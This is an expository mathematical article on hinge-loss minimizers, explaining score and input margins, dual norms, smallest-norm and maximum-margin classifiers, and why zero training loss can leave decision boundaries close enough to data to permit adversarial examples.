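# Hinge-loss minimizers: the geometry of their decision boundaries and their robustness to adversarial examples

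## Background: the hinge loss, two kinds of margin, and adversarial examples

The hinge loss is a function used to train classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images or e-mails into classes. It assigns each training example a penalty that depends on the classifier's output, and training adjusts the classifier to minimize the average penalty. The hinge loss is best known from the support vector machine, a classification method from the 1990s, but it can also be used to train neural networks.

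A minimizer of the loss is a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. The data are separable if some classifier of the kind under consideration gets every training example right, and the lowest average loss is then zero. Many classifiers reach zero, and they can put the border between the classes in different places. A border close to the data allows adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. E and Wojtowytsch (2020) raised this worry about hinge-loss minimizers in *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* and proposed choosing the minimizer with the smallest norm, a measure of size. Judging that proposal requires distinguishing two quantities that are both called "margin".

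### Scores and the hinge loss

In binary classification, the two classes are labeled +1 and −1. Most classifiers compute a real-valued score h(x) from the input x and predict +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero.

A linear classifier computes the score h(x) = w·x + b, where x is a list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in an image), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The boundary is a straight line if x has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. A neural network passes its input through several layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, so its boundary can bend.

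For an example x with label y, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·h(x)). An example with label +1 therefore incurs these losses:

| Score h(x) | Prediction | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong | 2 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 1 |
| 0.5 | right | 0.5 |
| 1 | right | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0 |

For label −1, the same losses apply to scores of the opposite sign. The prediction in the third row is right but still has a positive loss, as course notes from the University of Washington point out for scores between 0 and 1. The loss is zero for every score of 1 or more. A squared loss, (h(x) − y)², would give the score of 5 a penalty of 16 for overshooting its target of 1. E and Wojtowytsch call the hinge loss one-sided because it has no such penalty. They contrast it with losses of the cross-entropy type, which keep falling as the score grows and never reach zero.

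### Score margin and input margin

The product y·h(x) in the formula is the score margin, which is the score measured in the direction of the correct label. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, and the hinge loss is zero exactly when this margin is at least 1. The input margin is the distance from x to the decision boundary, in the units of the input. Textbooks often call these the functional margin and the geometric margin, respectively. Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, notes that people often call the score margin simply the "margin" and that this does no harm as long as the size of w stays fixed. The hinge loss alone does not fix the size of w.

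For a linear classifier a short calculation connects the two. If p and q both lie on the boundary, then w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting gives w·(p − q) = 0. So w stands at a right angle to the boundary, and the shortest way from x to the boundary runs along w. Write ‖w‖ for the Euclidean length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A step of length t from x against the direction of w ends at x − t·w/‖w‖, and because w·w = ‖w‖², the score there is w·x + b − t‖w‖. The step reaches the boundary when this is zero, at t = (w·x + b)/‖w‖. On the other side of the boundary the sign flips, so in general

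distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), with label +1. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), whose score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

Doubling w and b raises the score of x to 40 and the length of w to 10, so the distance is still 4. Every input that had score zero still has score zero, so the boundary does not move and no prediction changes. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, use this doubling to show why the score margin is a poor measure of confidence: it can be made arbitrarily large without changing anything that matters. The hinge loss, however, does change. A correctly classified point with score 0.5 has a loss of 0.5 before the doubling and zero after it, although its distance from the boundary is the same.

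### Norms, dual norms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm is any consistent measure of the size of a list of numbers, such as the change made to an input. Besides Euclidean length, two norms matter for adversarial examples: the sum of the absolute values and the largest absolute value. For (3, 4), the Euclidean norm is 5, the sum norm is 7 and the largest-value norm is 4. The largest-value norm is a natural choice for images because limiting it to 0.01 means that no pixel may change by more than 0.01.

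The distance to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure changes to the input, and the formula for it must use the matching norm of w, called the dual norm. When the input changes by r, a linear score changes by w·r. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·r over all r of size 1. For example, if the size of r is its largest absolute entry and w = (3, 4), the largest change comes from r = (1, 1), which raises the score by 7. This is the sum of the absolute entries of w, and the same reasoning works for any w, so the sum norm is dual to the largest-value norm. The reverse also holds, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

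A change that takes a point from a score of 20 to the boundary must move the score by 20. The smallest such change has size 20 divided by the dual norm of w. In the example, this distance is 20/5 = 4 in the Euclidean norm, 20/7 ≈ 2.86 in the largest-value norm and 20/4 = 5 in the sum norm. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave a closed form for the nearest point on a plane in an arbitrary norm.

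The choice of norm makes a small difference in two dimensions but a large one with many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 784 pixels and its weights all have absolute value 0.1. The Euclidean norm of w is 2.8 and its sum norm is 78.4. Reducing a score of 1 to 0 takes a change of Euclidean length 0.36, or a change of less than 0.013 in every pixel. Penalizing the wrong norm of w could therefore leave a classifier exposed to the kind of change the penalty was meant to guard against.

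Curved boundaries have no such formula, but the score's Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on a point's distance from the boundary. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. For a linear score it is the dual norm of w, so 5 in the Euclidean example. For any score, a correctly classified point with score margin s lies at least s/L from the boundary, because the score cannot reach zero over a shorter distance. A lemma of E and Wojtowytsch applies the same argument to both classes. A classifier with zero hinge loss has a score of at most −1 on one class and at least +1 on the other, so if its Lipschitz constant is L, the two classes must lie at least 2/L apart.

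The bound s/L can be far smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Suppose a score on the number line equals x up to x = 2 and then climbs ten times as steeply. At x = 1 the score is 1 and the boundary is at distance 1, but L is 10 because of the steeper part beyond x = 2, so the bound is only 0.1. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in real networks. Nearly every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training, and the easily computed estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually much too large.

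### Where the hinge loss came from

According to *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995), the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed the first algorithm for separating two groups in 1936 and recommended a linear rule. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1962. In its simplest form, the perceptron is a linear classifier that updates w only when it misclassifies a training example. It then adds a multiple of y·x to w, which moves that example's score towards the correct side. The procedure stops once every training point is on the correct side, and it keeps whatever boundary it has then.

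In 1965, Vapnik singled out the separating boundary with the largest margin between the two classes, aiming for accuracy on new data. Cortes and Vapnik cite a bound by which the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected share of training points that touch the margin, and these are often few. In *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992) turned the idea into a practical algorithm and extended it to curved boundaries. They mapped each input to a longer list of features and separated the classes linearly there. Their algorithm maximises a distance between lists of features, which equals the input margin only when the features are the inputs themselves. For example, if the map multiplied every input by 100, a feature margin of 1 would correspond to an input margin of 0.01. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik list robustness among the algorithm's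 advantages, but they mean robustness to small errors in the classifier's parameters.

All this assumed separable data. Cortes and Vapnik dropped this assumption by giving each training point a slack ξ ≥ 0 and requiring only that its score margin be at least 1 − ξ. Their training objective penalises both slack and the size of w. For a given classifier, the least slack a point needs is max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), which is the hinge loss. In the form that Ng and Ma teach, training minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the total slack.

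The graph of the hinge loss is a sloping line joined to a flat one, like a hinge. In 1998 Gentile and Warmuth, in *Linear Hinge Loss and Average Margin*, looked for the loss function that would produce the perceptron's updates and found one with this shape, which they called the linear hinge loss. Its bend is at a score margin of 0, so every correct prediction has zero loss. But setting w and b to zero then also gives zero loss on any data, and moving the bend to 1 rules out this degenerate solution. Yu similarly notes that any positive threshold would work as well as 1 in the support vector machine, because changing it only rescales w.

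The term ½‖w‖² is a form of regularisation, which means adding a term to the training objective that penalises some parameter values regardless of how well they fit the data. In neural networks the usual version is weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that w = (3, 4) already gives every training point a score margin of at least 1. Doubling w and b leaves the hinge loss at zero but raises ‖w‖² from 25 to 100, so the regularised objective is lower for the original weights.

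People call the hinge loss a "maximum-margin" loss because the support vector machine objective pairs it with a penalty on ‖w‖². If the smallest score margin on the training set is exactly 1, the smallest input margin is 1/‖w‖, so a smaller norm means a wider margin. Ng and Ma likewise explain that a small ‖w‖² makes the margin large, while the slack term ensures that most examples have a score margin of at least 1. Yu writes the perceptron and the separable support vector machine with the same constraints, which require a score margin above a fixed positive threshold at every training point. The only difference is that the support vector machine minimises ½‖w‖², while the perceptron has nothing to minimise. On separable data, driving the hinge loss to zero without a norm term therefore solves the perceptron's problem, and any preference for a wide margin has to come from somewhere else,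 perhaps from the training procedure.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for an image with a change too small to notice that makes a network misclassify it. Brau and colleagues also credit the discovery to Battista Biggio and co-workers, who independently showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by perturbing their inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also requires that the classifier label the original input correctly.

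Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 show how much more damage a deliberately chosen perturbation can do than random noise. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they found perturbations with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel that reduced a small neural network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. Goodfellow and colleagues later argued that the main cause was the networks' linear behavior, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting. The 784-pixel calculation above shows how a linear score can be so fragile, since hundreds of tiny changes all push it the same way.

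To find these images, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation r, in Euclidean length, for which the classifier gives x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays in its permitted range. With two classes and no limit on pixel values, this means finding the nearest point across the decision boundary. So for a correctly classified point, the input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. (Strictly, a perturbation of exactly that size ends on the boundary, and any further push crosses it.) With more than two classes, the boundary lies where the two highest scores are equal.

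For a neural network the exact minimum is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate search. Such a search gives only an upper bound on the input margin, because it may miss a smaller perturbation. The quantity s/L gives a lower bound, and the two bounds are often far apart.

Training acts on the margins of the training points, but an attacker usually starts from a new input. If a training point has input margin m, any new input at distance d < m from it gets the same label and has an input margin of at least m − d. If a new input is not within the input margin of any training point, the training margins don't guarantee its label or its margin.

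## What zero hinge loss leaves undecided about the boundary

E and Wojtowytsch's worry about hinge-loss minimizers rests on a short argument. A classifier h has zero hinge loss exactly when y·h(x) ≥ 1 at every data point. If h classifies every point correctly with score margins of at least some positive number c, however small, then h/c has score margins of at least 1. So h/c has zero loss and is a minimizer, with the same decision boundary as h.

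Any boundary that separates a training set is therefore the boundary of some minimizer. A boundary that almost touches one class can achieve the same zero loss as one midway between the two. E and Wojtowytsch say only that this "may" make the minimizers more vulnerable. The hedge is appropriate because the argument proves that minimizers with bad boundaries exist, not that training finds them.

The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x))², is zero for the same scores as the hinge loss, so on separable data it has the same minimizers. Squaring changes only how fast the loss grows when the score margin is below 1.

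### What the argument needs

Zero hinge loss requires separable data. If no classifier in the class gets every training point right, at least one of the n points always has a loss of 1 or more, so the average loss cannot fall below 1/n. Dividing the scores by a small c can then increase the loss. For example, a misclassified point with a score margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5, and dividing its score by 0.01 raises that loss to 51.

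The scores must also stay away from zero on the data. A correct classifier meets this condition on any finite training set, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive, but it can fail to do so on a whole distribution. In an example from E and Wojtowytsch, the negative class fills the interval from −1 to 0 and the positive class the interval from 0 to 1. The score kx is right everywhere, but inputs close to 0 have scores close to 0 for any k. If the inputs are spread evenly, the average hinge loss is 1/(2k) for k ≥ 1, which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. It shrinks more slowly if the data are concentrated near 0. No continuous score achieves zero loss here, but the boundary's position is hardly in doubt, since any boundary other than 0 gets some inputs wrong.

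Finally, the class of classifiers must be closed under rescaling, meaning that it contains h/c whenever it contains h. Linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks meet this condition, because dividing the last layer's weights and constant by c divides the score by c. A class with a cap on the Lipschitz constant does not, since dividing a score by 0.01 makes it a hundred times steeper. If the cap is L, zero loss guarantees an input margin of at least 1/L.

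Capping the size of the scores has no such effect, because a score confined to the range from −1 to 1 can still switch from one end to the other over a very short distance, anywhere between the classes. García and Petersen (2025), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, train networks on the hinge loss with outputs confined to a fixed range. They also cap the number and size of the weights, and those caps, not the fixed range, limit the steepness.

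### Two points on a line

Suppose the training set has one point at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1, and the score is k(x − t) with k > 0, so the boundary is at t. The score margins are k(1 + t) and k(1 − t). For t strictly between the points, both margins are at least 1 exactly when k ≥ 1/(1 − |t|). Every such t therefore gives zero hinge loss once k is large enough.

| Boundary t | Smallest k with zero loss | Input margin of the point at −1 | Input margin of the point at +1 |
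|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

With t = 0.99 and k = 100, the point at +1 has a score of 1 and zero hinge loss. Moving it to 0.98 changes its score to −1.

The smallest k that gives zero loss grows as the boundary approaches a point, so the minimizer with the smallest norm has t = 0 here. But a large k doesn't prove that the boundary is bad, since t = 0 with k = 100 also gives zero loss.

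In this example, zero squared loss, (h(x) − y)², would determine the boundary. It requires k(1 + t) and k(1 − t) both to equal 1, so k = 1 and t = 0. The solution is unique because the score must be a straight line and there are no unused directions.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Take two points in the plane, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and a linear score with weights (1, m) and no constant. The second coordinate of both points is zero, so their scores are 1 and −1 and the hinge loss is zero for every m. Changing m does not merely rescale the score function. Any other loss computed from these two scores also has the same value for every m, so switching to another such loss would not determine m.

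The distance from each point to the boundary is 1/√(1 + m²), which is 1 for m = 0 and about 0.1 for m = 10. At m = 10 the boundary almost lies along the axis that contains the data. The boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10), so the smallest adversarial change is almost entirely in the coordinate that never varied in training.

Many small weights can bring the boundary as close as one large weight can, as in the earlier 784-pixel example. If there are n unused weights of size m, the distance to the boundary is 1/√(1 + nm²) in the Euclidean norm and 1/(1 + nm) in the largest-value norm. With 783 unused weights of 1, these distances are about 0.036 and 0.0013. Setting the unused weights to zero would make both distances 1. Even unused weights of 0.001 reduce the largest-value distance to 0.56, while the Euclidean distance stays within a tenth of a percent of 1.

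Real images come fairly close to this situation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 86 directions account for 90% of the variance and 153 for 95%. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs described by 3,072 numbers each, the counts are 98 and 216. The images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so weights there affect the training scores a little.

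We should also expect nonzero weights in unused directions, because networks usually start from random weights and training doesn't change the weights in those directions. Each gradient step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, which have no component in an unused direction. Melamed and colleagues use this fact to prove that small perturbations perpendicular to the data can flip the predictions of trained two-layer networks. Their theorem is for the logistic loss, but the weights in unused directions also stay fixed under the hinge loss. The theorem requires many more unused directions than neurons, so with 784-dimensional inputs it allows only a few neurons.

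### A boundary wrapped around each training point

Zero hinge loss constrains classifiers with curved boundaries far less. In the earlier example with points at −1 and +1, the score −x gets both wrong. Adding a narrow triangular spike of height 2 at +1 and subtracting the same spike at −1 makes the score −1 + 2 = 1 at +1 and 1 − 2 = −1 at −1, so the hinge loss is zero. If each spike extends 0.002 to either side, the score crosses zero about 0.001 from each training point. Beyond that distance, the classifier again gives the label opposite to the nearest training point's.

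A two-layer network with eight ReLU neurons, which apply the function max(0, z), can compute this score. Three neurons make each triangular spike, and two make the term −x. The same construction works for any finite set of distinct training points. It starts with a score that equals the label at each point, reverses its sign everywhere, and adds a spike of height 2 times the label at each point. The final scores at the training points equal the labels, +1 or −1, so the squared loss is zero too. Penalizing scores that overshoot their targets therefore doesn't determine the boundary when the class of score functions is this rich.

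This classifier gets almost everything wrong on new data, so anyone who tested it would notice the problem at once. A slightly different construction is harder to catch. It takes the sensible score x and subtracts a spike of height 2, centered at 0.999 and reaching only 0.0001 to either side. The training point at +1 keeps its score of 1 but has an adversarial example 0.001 away. Test accuracy hardly changes, because new inputs from a spread-out distribution almost never land in that interval.

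The gap between average and worst-case error also appears in regression, where the target is a number rather than a class. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that changing a fitted function on a set of probability zero leaves its ordinary squared error unchanged but can add unavoidable error when an attacker can move the input.

*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) shows that standard methods can also produce fragile minimizers, without anyone building in spikes on purpose. In its examples, each input is a single number, and the model fits a linear score to many sinusoidal or polynomial features of that number. The fitting rule picks the smallest feature weights that reproduce the training labels exactly, so the result also has zero hinge loss. The resulting classifier does well on new inputs,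 but its performance provably degrades under small adversarial perturbations, even when every training label is correct.

Good minimizers exist alongside the bad ones. Mücke and Steinwart, in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime with Application to Neural Network*, prove a similar result for ordinary accuracy in least-squares regression. For large enough networks, some fits with zero training error predict new data very well, while others "fail in the worst sense".

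For input margins, E and Wojtowytsch supply a good minimizer explicitly. Suppose the closest points of the two classes are a distance δ apart, and let the score be

h(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / δ.

This classifier assigns each input to the nearer class. It has zero hinge loss and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/δ, so every data point lies at least δ/2 from the boundary. No correct classifier with a continuous score can guarantee a larger distance, because the boundary must cross between the two closest points with opposite labels. If the function class contains both this score and the spikes, the smallest input margin of a zero-loss classifier can be anything from δ/2 down to almost zero.

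### A finite sample and a whole distribution

More data would rule out some of these boundaries. If a continuous score has zero average hinge loss over the whole distribution, and not just on a sample, then its score margin is at least 1 throughout the support, so the boundary cannot enter the support. The support is roughly the region where inputs can occur.

Suppose the negative inputs fill the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 and the positive inputs fill the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. A boundary wrapped around individual points now has a positive loss, and so does a narrow dip inside either interval. Zero loss still leaves the position of the boundary in the gap undecided. The score 100(x − 0.49) has zero loss on the entire distribution, although an input at 0.5 is only 0.01 from the boundary. An input at 1 is safer, at a distance of 0.51, because a boundary with zero loss cannot enter the interval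 around it.

Inputs deep inside the support are protected in this way, but some supports have no interior. In the plane example with weights (1, m), suppose the data fill two segments of the horizontal axis, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The loss is still zero for every m, even with infinitely many training points. The segments have no thickness in the plane, so a small vertical step takes any input off the support. Images that vary mostly in a limited number of directions resemble these segments more than solid intervals.

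If a classifier has zero expected loss, its adversarial examples must lie off the support, where the distribution assigns no labels. Calling them errors therefore requires another reason, usually that a person would see the same object before and after the change. Melamed and colleagues add the geometric reason that a step perpendicular to the data brings the input no closer to examples of the other class.

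Attacks on trained networks do seem to move images away from the data in this way. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The experiment approximated the set of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It then split adversarial perturbations into a part along this set and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was large and hard to interpret. The part along the set was small and made the changes a person would expect, such as starting to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. The accuracy of the split depends on how well the autoencoder approximates the set.

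### When the classes overlap

In many problems the same input can carry either label. Write η for the probability that an input x has label +1. If the classifier gives x a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss there is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2η)s.

This is a straight line in s, so the best score is at one end: +1 if η is above ½ and −1 if it is below. Moving the score past that end does not reduce the expected loss. With η = 0.8, the expected loss is 1 at a score of 0, 0.4 at a score of 1 and 0.6 at a score of 2. If the class allows any function, the minimizer is therefore the label of the more likely class. The flat region that left much undecided on separable data remains only where η is exactly 0 or 1, because elsewhere increasing the size of the score beyond 1 adds loss on the inputs with the less likely label.

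*Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (2012) lists different minimizers for the hinge and the squared hinge. For the squared hinge, the best score is 2η − 1, or 0.6 in the example. Both minimizers change sign where η crosses ½, so they agree on the boundary.

That boundary is the best one for accuracy, but many inputs may lie close to it. García and Petersen address this by assuming that the data satisfy a margin condition, meaning that the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is at most Cε^γ for some positive constants C and γ. With C = 1 and γ = 2, at most 1% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Outside the support of the data, η is undefined and the loss still does not constrain the score.

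These results concern the expected loss. In a finite sample, each input usually appears once, with one label, and a flexible classifier can fit all the labels, including the unlikely ones. *Overfitting or perfect fitting* (2018) proves that this creates adversarial examples everywhere if both labels have positive probability at every input and the classifier fits every training label while approaching the best possible accuracy as the sample grows. Given enough data, every input then lies within any chosen distance of a point where the classifier disagrees with the likelier label. This happens because some training points carry the unlikely label, the classifier reproduces it there, and such points eventually appear in every neighborhood. The regions of error around these points can be so small that random test inputs almost never fall in them.

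This result is stronger than the examples on separable data because it applies to every classifier of this kind with zero hinge loss on the sample, so choosing a better one among them does not help. The remedy is to allow some training points a positive loss, as the support vector machine does with slack. However, the theorem is weak in high dimensions. With ten inputs that range from 0 to 1, having a point within 0.1 of every location takes almost four billion points.

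Restricting the class to linear classifiers brings different problems. In *Differentially Private Learning with Margin Guarantees*, Bassily, Mohri and Suresh (2022) construct a distribution on the line with a unique hinge minimizer of huge norm. The score is wx, with no constant term, and γ now stands for a small distance. Nearly all the probability is at γ with label +1 and at −γ with label −1. The remaining γ/2 is split equally between +1 with label −1 and −1 with label +1. As w grows from zero, the loss falls until w = 1/γ, where the points at ±γ reach a score margin of 1. The loss then rises because only the mislabeled points still contribute to it.

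For γ = 0.01, the minimizer is w = 100, with an expected loss of 0.505 and an error rate of 0.5%. A weight of 1 has a loss of about 0.995 but the same error rate, because every positive w puts the boundary at 0. Bassily and colleagues use the example to criticize learning guarantees that get worse as the minimizer's norm grows. The example also shows that a large norm need not mean a misplaced boundary, since most of the data lie 0.01 from the boundary whether w is 1 or 100.

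In more than one dimension, the boundary can be wrong. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) constructs distributions in which the most accurate classifier is linear, but weights pointing in a different direction have a lower hinge loss. They exist even when label noise is very rare. The boundary can also vanish. In experiments with one class much more common than the other, *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) reports that some support vector machines set all the weights to zero and the constant to 1 or −1, so they predicted the same class for every input.

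## Linear classifiers: what choosing the smallest norm adds

E and Wojtowytsch's smallest-norm proposal is easiest to check for a linear classifier with score w·x + b. If the norm is the Euclidean length of w, the simplest choice, the proposal provably works as intended on the training points, because the zero-loss classifier with the shortest w has the largest input margin.

### The shortest weights give the widest margin

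If a linear classifier has zero hinge loss, every training point has a score margin of at least 1. A point's distance from the boundary is its score margin divided by ‖w‖, so every training point lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. This lower bound can be loose, because scaling up w and b shrinks it without moving the boundary.

For the shortest weights, w\*, the bound is exact. If the smallest score margin were 1.25, for example, dividing w\* and b by 1.25 would shorten the weights and keep the loss at zero, which is impossible because w\* is already the shortest. So some training point has a score margin of exactly 1 and lies exactly 1/‖w\*‖ from the boundary.

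No separating boundary is farther from its closest training point than the one given by w\*. Suppose a boundary separates the data and lies at distance γ from the closest training point. Rescaling its weights so that the smallest score margin is 1 gives zero loss and weights of length 1/γ. Since w\* is the shortest weight vector with zero loss, γ is at most 1/‖w\*‖. No other boundary achieves this distance, because the average of two different zero-loss weight vectors of equal length also has zero loss and is shorter than either.

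The smallest-norm minimizer is therefore the hard-margin support vector machine. *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* (Molitor, Needell and Ward, 2019) defines the hard-margin problem as finding the shortest w with zero hinge loss. In the earlier example with points at −1 and +1, this classifier has the score x and a margin of 1.

The smallest-norm solution w\* also has no component orthogonal to all the training inputs, because such a component would increase the norm without changing any training score.

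### A penalty in place of a constraint

The support vector machine objective given earlier replaces the constraint of zero loss with a penalty. Up to scaling, it is

average hinge loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with λ > 0. A large λ here corresponds to a small C there.

Suppose the training points are γ with label +1 and −γ with label −1, and the score is kx. The average loss is 1 − γk until k reaches 1/γ, and zero after that. Before that point, raising k reduces the loss at the rate γ and increases the penalty at the rate λk. If λ is at most γ², raising k lowers the sum of loss and penalty until k reaches 1/γ, so the solution is exactly the hard-margin one. If λ is larger, the minimum is at k = γ/λ, and both points keep a positive loss.

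Molitor and colleagues note that every separable data set has such a threshold λ' > 0, below which the penalized solution equals the hard-margin solution instead of merely approaching it. The threshold exists because the slope of the hinge loss at its bend, where the score margin is exactly 1, can count as anything between −1 and 0. The vector w\* is a sum of terms αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, over the training points at the bend. The penalty pulls w\* towards zero with strength λ, and each of these points can offset a pull of up to 1/n along yᵢxᵢ, so they balance the penalty as long as λαᵢ ≤ 1/n for each of them. The squared hinge has no such threshold, because its slope at the bend is zero. In the example with γ = 1, its solution is k = 2/(2 + λ), which is below 1 for every positive λ.

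In practice λ' is usually unknown, and Molitor and colleagues warn that it can be very small if the classes are close together. In the example it is γ², so for points at ±0.01, λ must be at most 0.0001.

The set of optimal boundaries changes abruptly at λ = 0. Without a penalty, every separating boundary is optimal once its weights are large enough, but with any λ between 0 and λ', only the maximum-margin boundary is. When λ is tiny, though, a bad boundary's objective is only slightly higher than a good one's. With points at −1 and +1 and λ = 0.000001, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.9 adds only 0.00005 to the objective, so a training run that stops within 0.001 of the minimum could end at either boundary.

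### Which losses lead to the maximum margin

Other losses also lead to the maximum margin as the penalty vanishes. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, found a condition that is sufficient for this. They consider a loss C(m) that depends only on the score margin m and never increases with it. They sum it over the training points, add λ times a penalty on the weights, and let λ shrink to zero. The score is a weighted sum of features without a separate constant. Their condition is that for some T > 0, which may be infinite, and for every ε between 0 and 1,

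C((1 − ε)t) / C(t) → ∞ as t rises to T.

The loss near T must therefore be vastly larger for a slightly smaller score margin. If the data are separable and the condition holds, the direction of the weights tends to the maximum-margin direction.

The hinge loss meets the condition with T = 1. For ε = 0.1, the ratio is 10.9 at t = 0.99 and 100.9 at t = 0.999, and it keeps growing as t approaches 1.

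For the hinge loss, the proof comes down to one comparison. Let u be any weight vector of length 1 that separates the data, and let m be its smallest score margin. The longer vector u/m has zero loss and length 1/m, so with a penalty of λ‖w‖² its objective is λ/m². The penalized solution must do at least as well, which limits both parts of its objective:

- Its loss is at most λ/m², which vanishes with λ, so its smallest score margin rises to 1. It cannot go above 1, since shorter weights would then have the same zero loss and a smaller penalty.
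- Its penalty is at most λ/m², so its length is at most 1/m.

The input margin is the smallest score margin divided by the length, so in the limit it is at least m. This holds for every separating u, including the maximum-margin one.

The squared hinge also qualifies with T = 1, and the exponential loss e^(−m) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) qualify with T = ∞. The last two losses never reach zero, so the weights grow without limit as λ shrinks, and only their direction converges.

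The losses 1/m and m² fail. For 1/m the ratio is 1/(1 − ε) for every t. For m² it is (1 − ε)², and this loss increases with the score margin. Suppose two weight vectors of length 1 are applied to three training points. Vector A gives score margins of 1, 1 and 1, and vector B gives 0.9, 10 and 10. The total of 1/m is 3 for A and about 1.3 for B, and it stays lower for B however much both vectors are lengthened by the same factor. The total exponential loss is also lower for B at first. Once both vectors are 20 times as long, however, it is about 2.5 times as large for B as for A, because the point to which B originally gave a margin of 0.9 now has a larger loss than all three points under A combined.

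### The norm in the penalty decides which perturbations count

These arguments also hold for norms other than the Euclidean norm. A point's distance to the boundary in a given norm is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of w, so penalizing a norm of w maximizes the distance measured in its dual norm. A Euclidean penalty guards against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights guards against perturbations that change each coordinate by a limited amount. Rosset and colleagues draw this conclusion from Mangasarian's distance formula.

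The two penalties can lead to very different classifiers. Suppose there are 101 coordinates and two training points, a = (2, 1, 1, …, 1) with label +1 and −a with label −1. The smallest Euclidean norm with zero loss belongs to w = a/104, which uses every coordinate. The smallest sum norm belongs to w = (0.5, 0, …, 0), which uses only the first. The distances from each training point to the two boundaries are:

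| Classifier | Euclidean distance | Largest-value distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Euclidean norm | 10.2 | 1.02 |
| Smallest sum norm | 2 | 2 |

Changes of up to 1.5 in each coordinate can fool only the first classifier, while changes of Euclidean length up to 3 can fool only the second.

A similar match holds in linear regression with more coordinates than training points. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that the exact fit with the smallest dual norm also minimizes the worst-case training error under perturbations, but only up to a certain perturbation size.

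### New points are another matter

All these guarantees concern training points. For predicting new points, Rosset and colleagues thought that statistical intuition and some experiments favored a larger penalty over maximizing the margin, although maximum-margin classifiers had often done reasonably well.

Maximizing the training margin can lead away from the true boundary, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each input has 8,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. Among 1,000 training points, the one closest to the true boundary is typically only about 0.001 from it. Yet some linear classifier keeps all 1,000 points at least about 2.6 from its own boundary. (The shortest weights that give every point a score equal to its label, 1 or −1, have a squared length of at most about 1,000/7,000.) This margin comes mostly from the 7,999 coordinates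 that are unrelated to the label. In so many dimensions the training points are nearly at right angles to each other, so a linear classifier can separate them with a wide margin however they are labeled.

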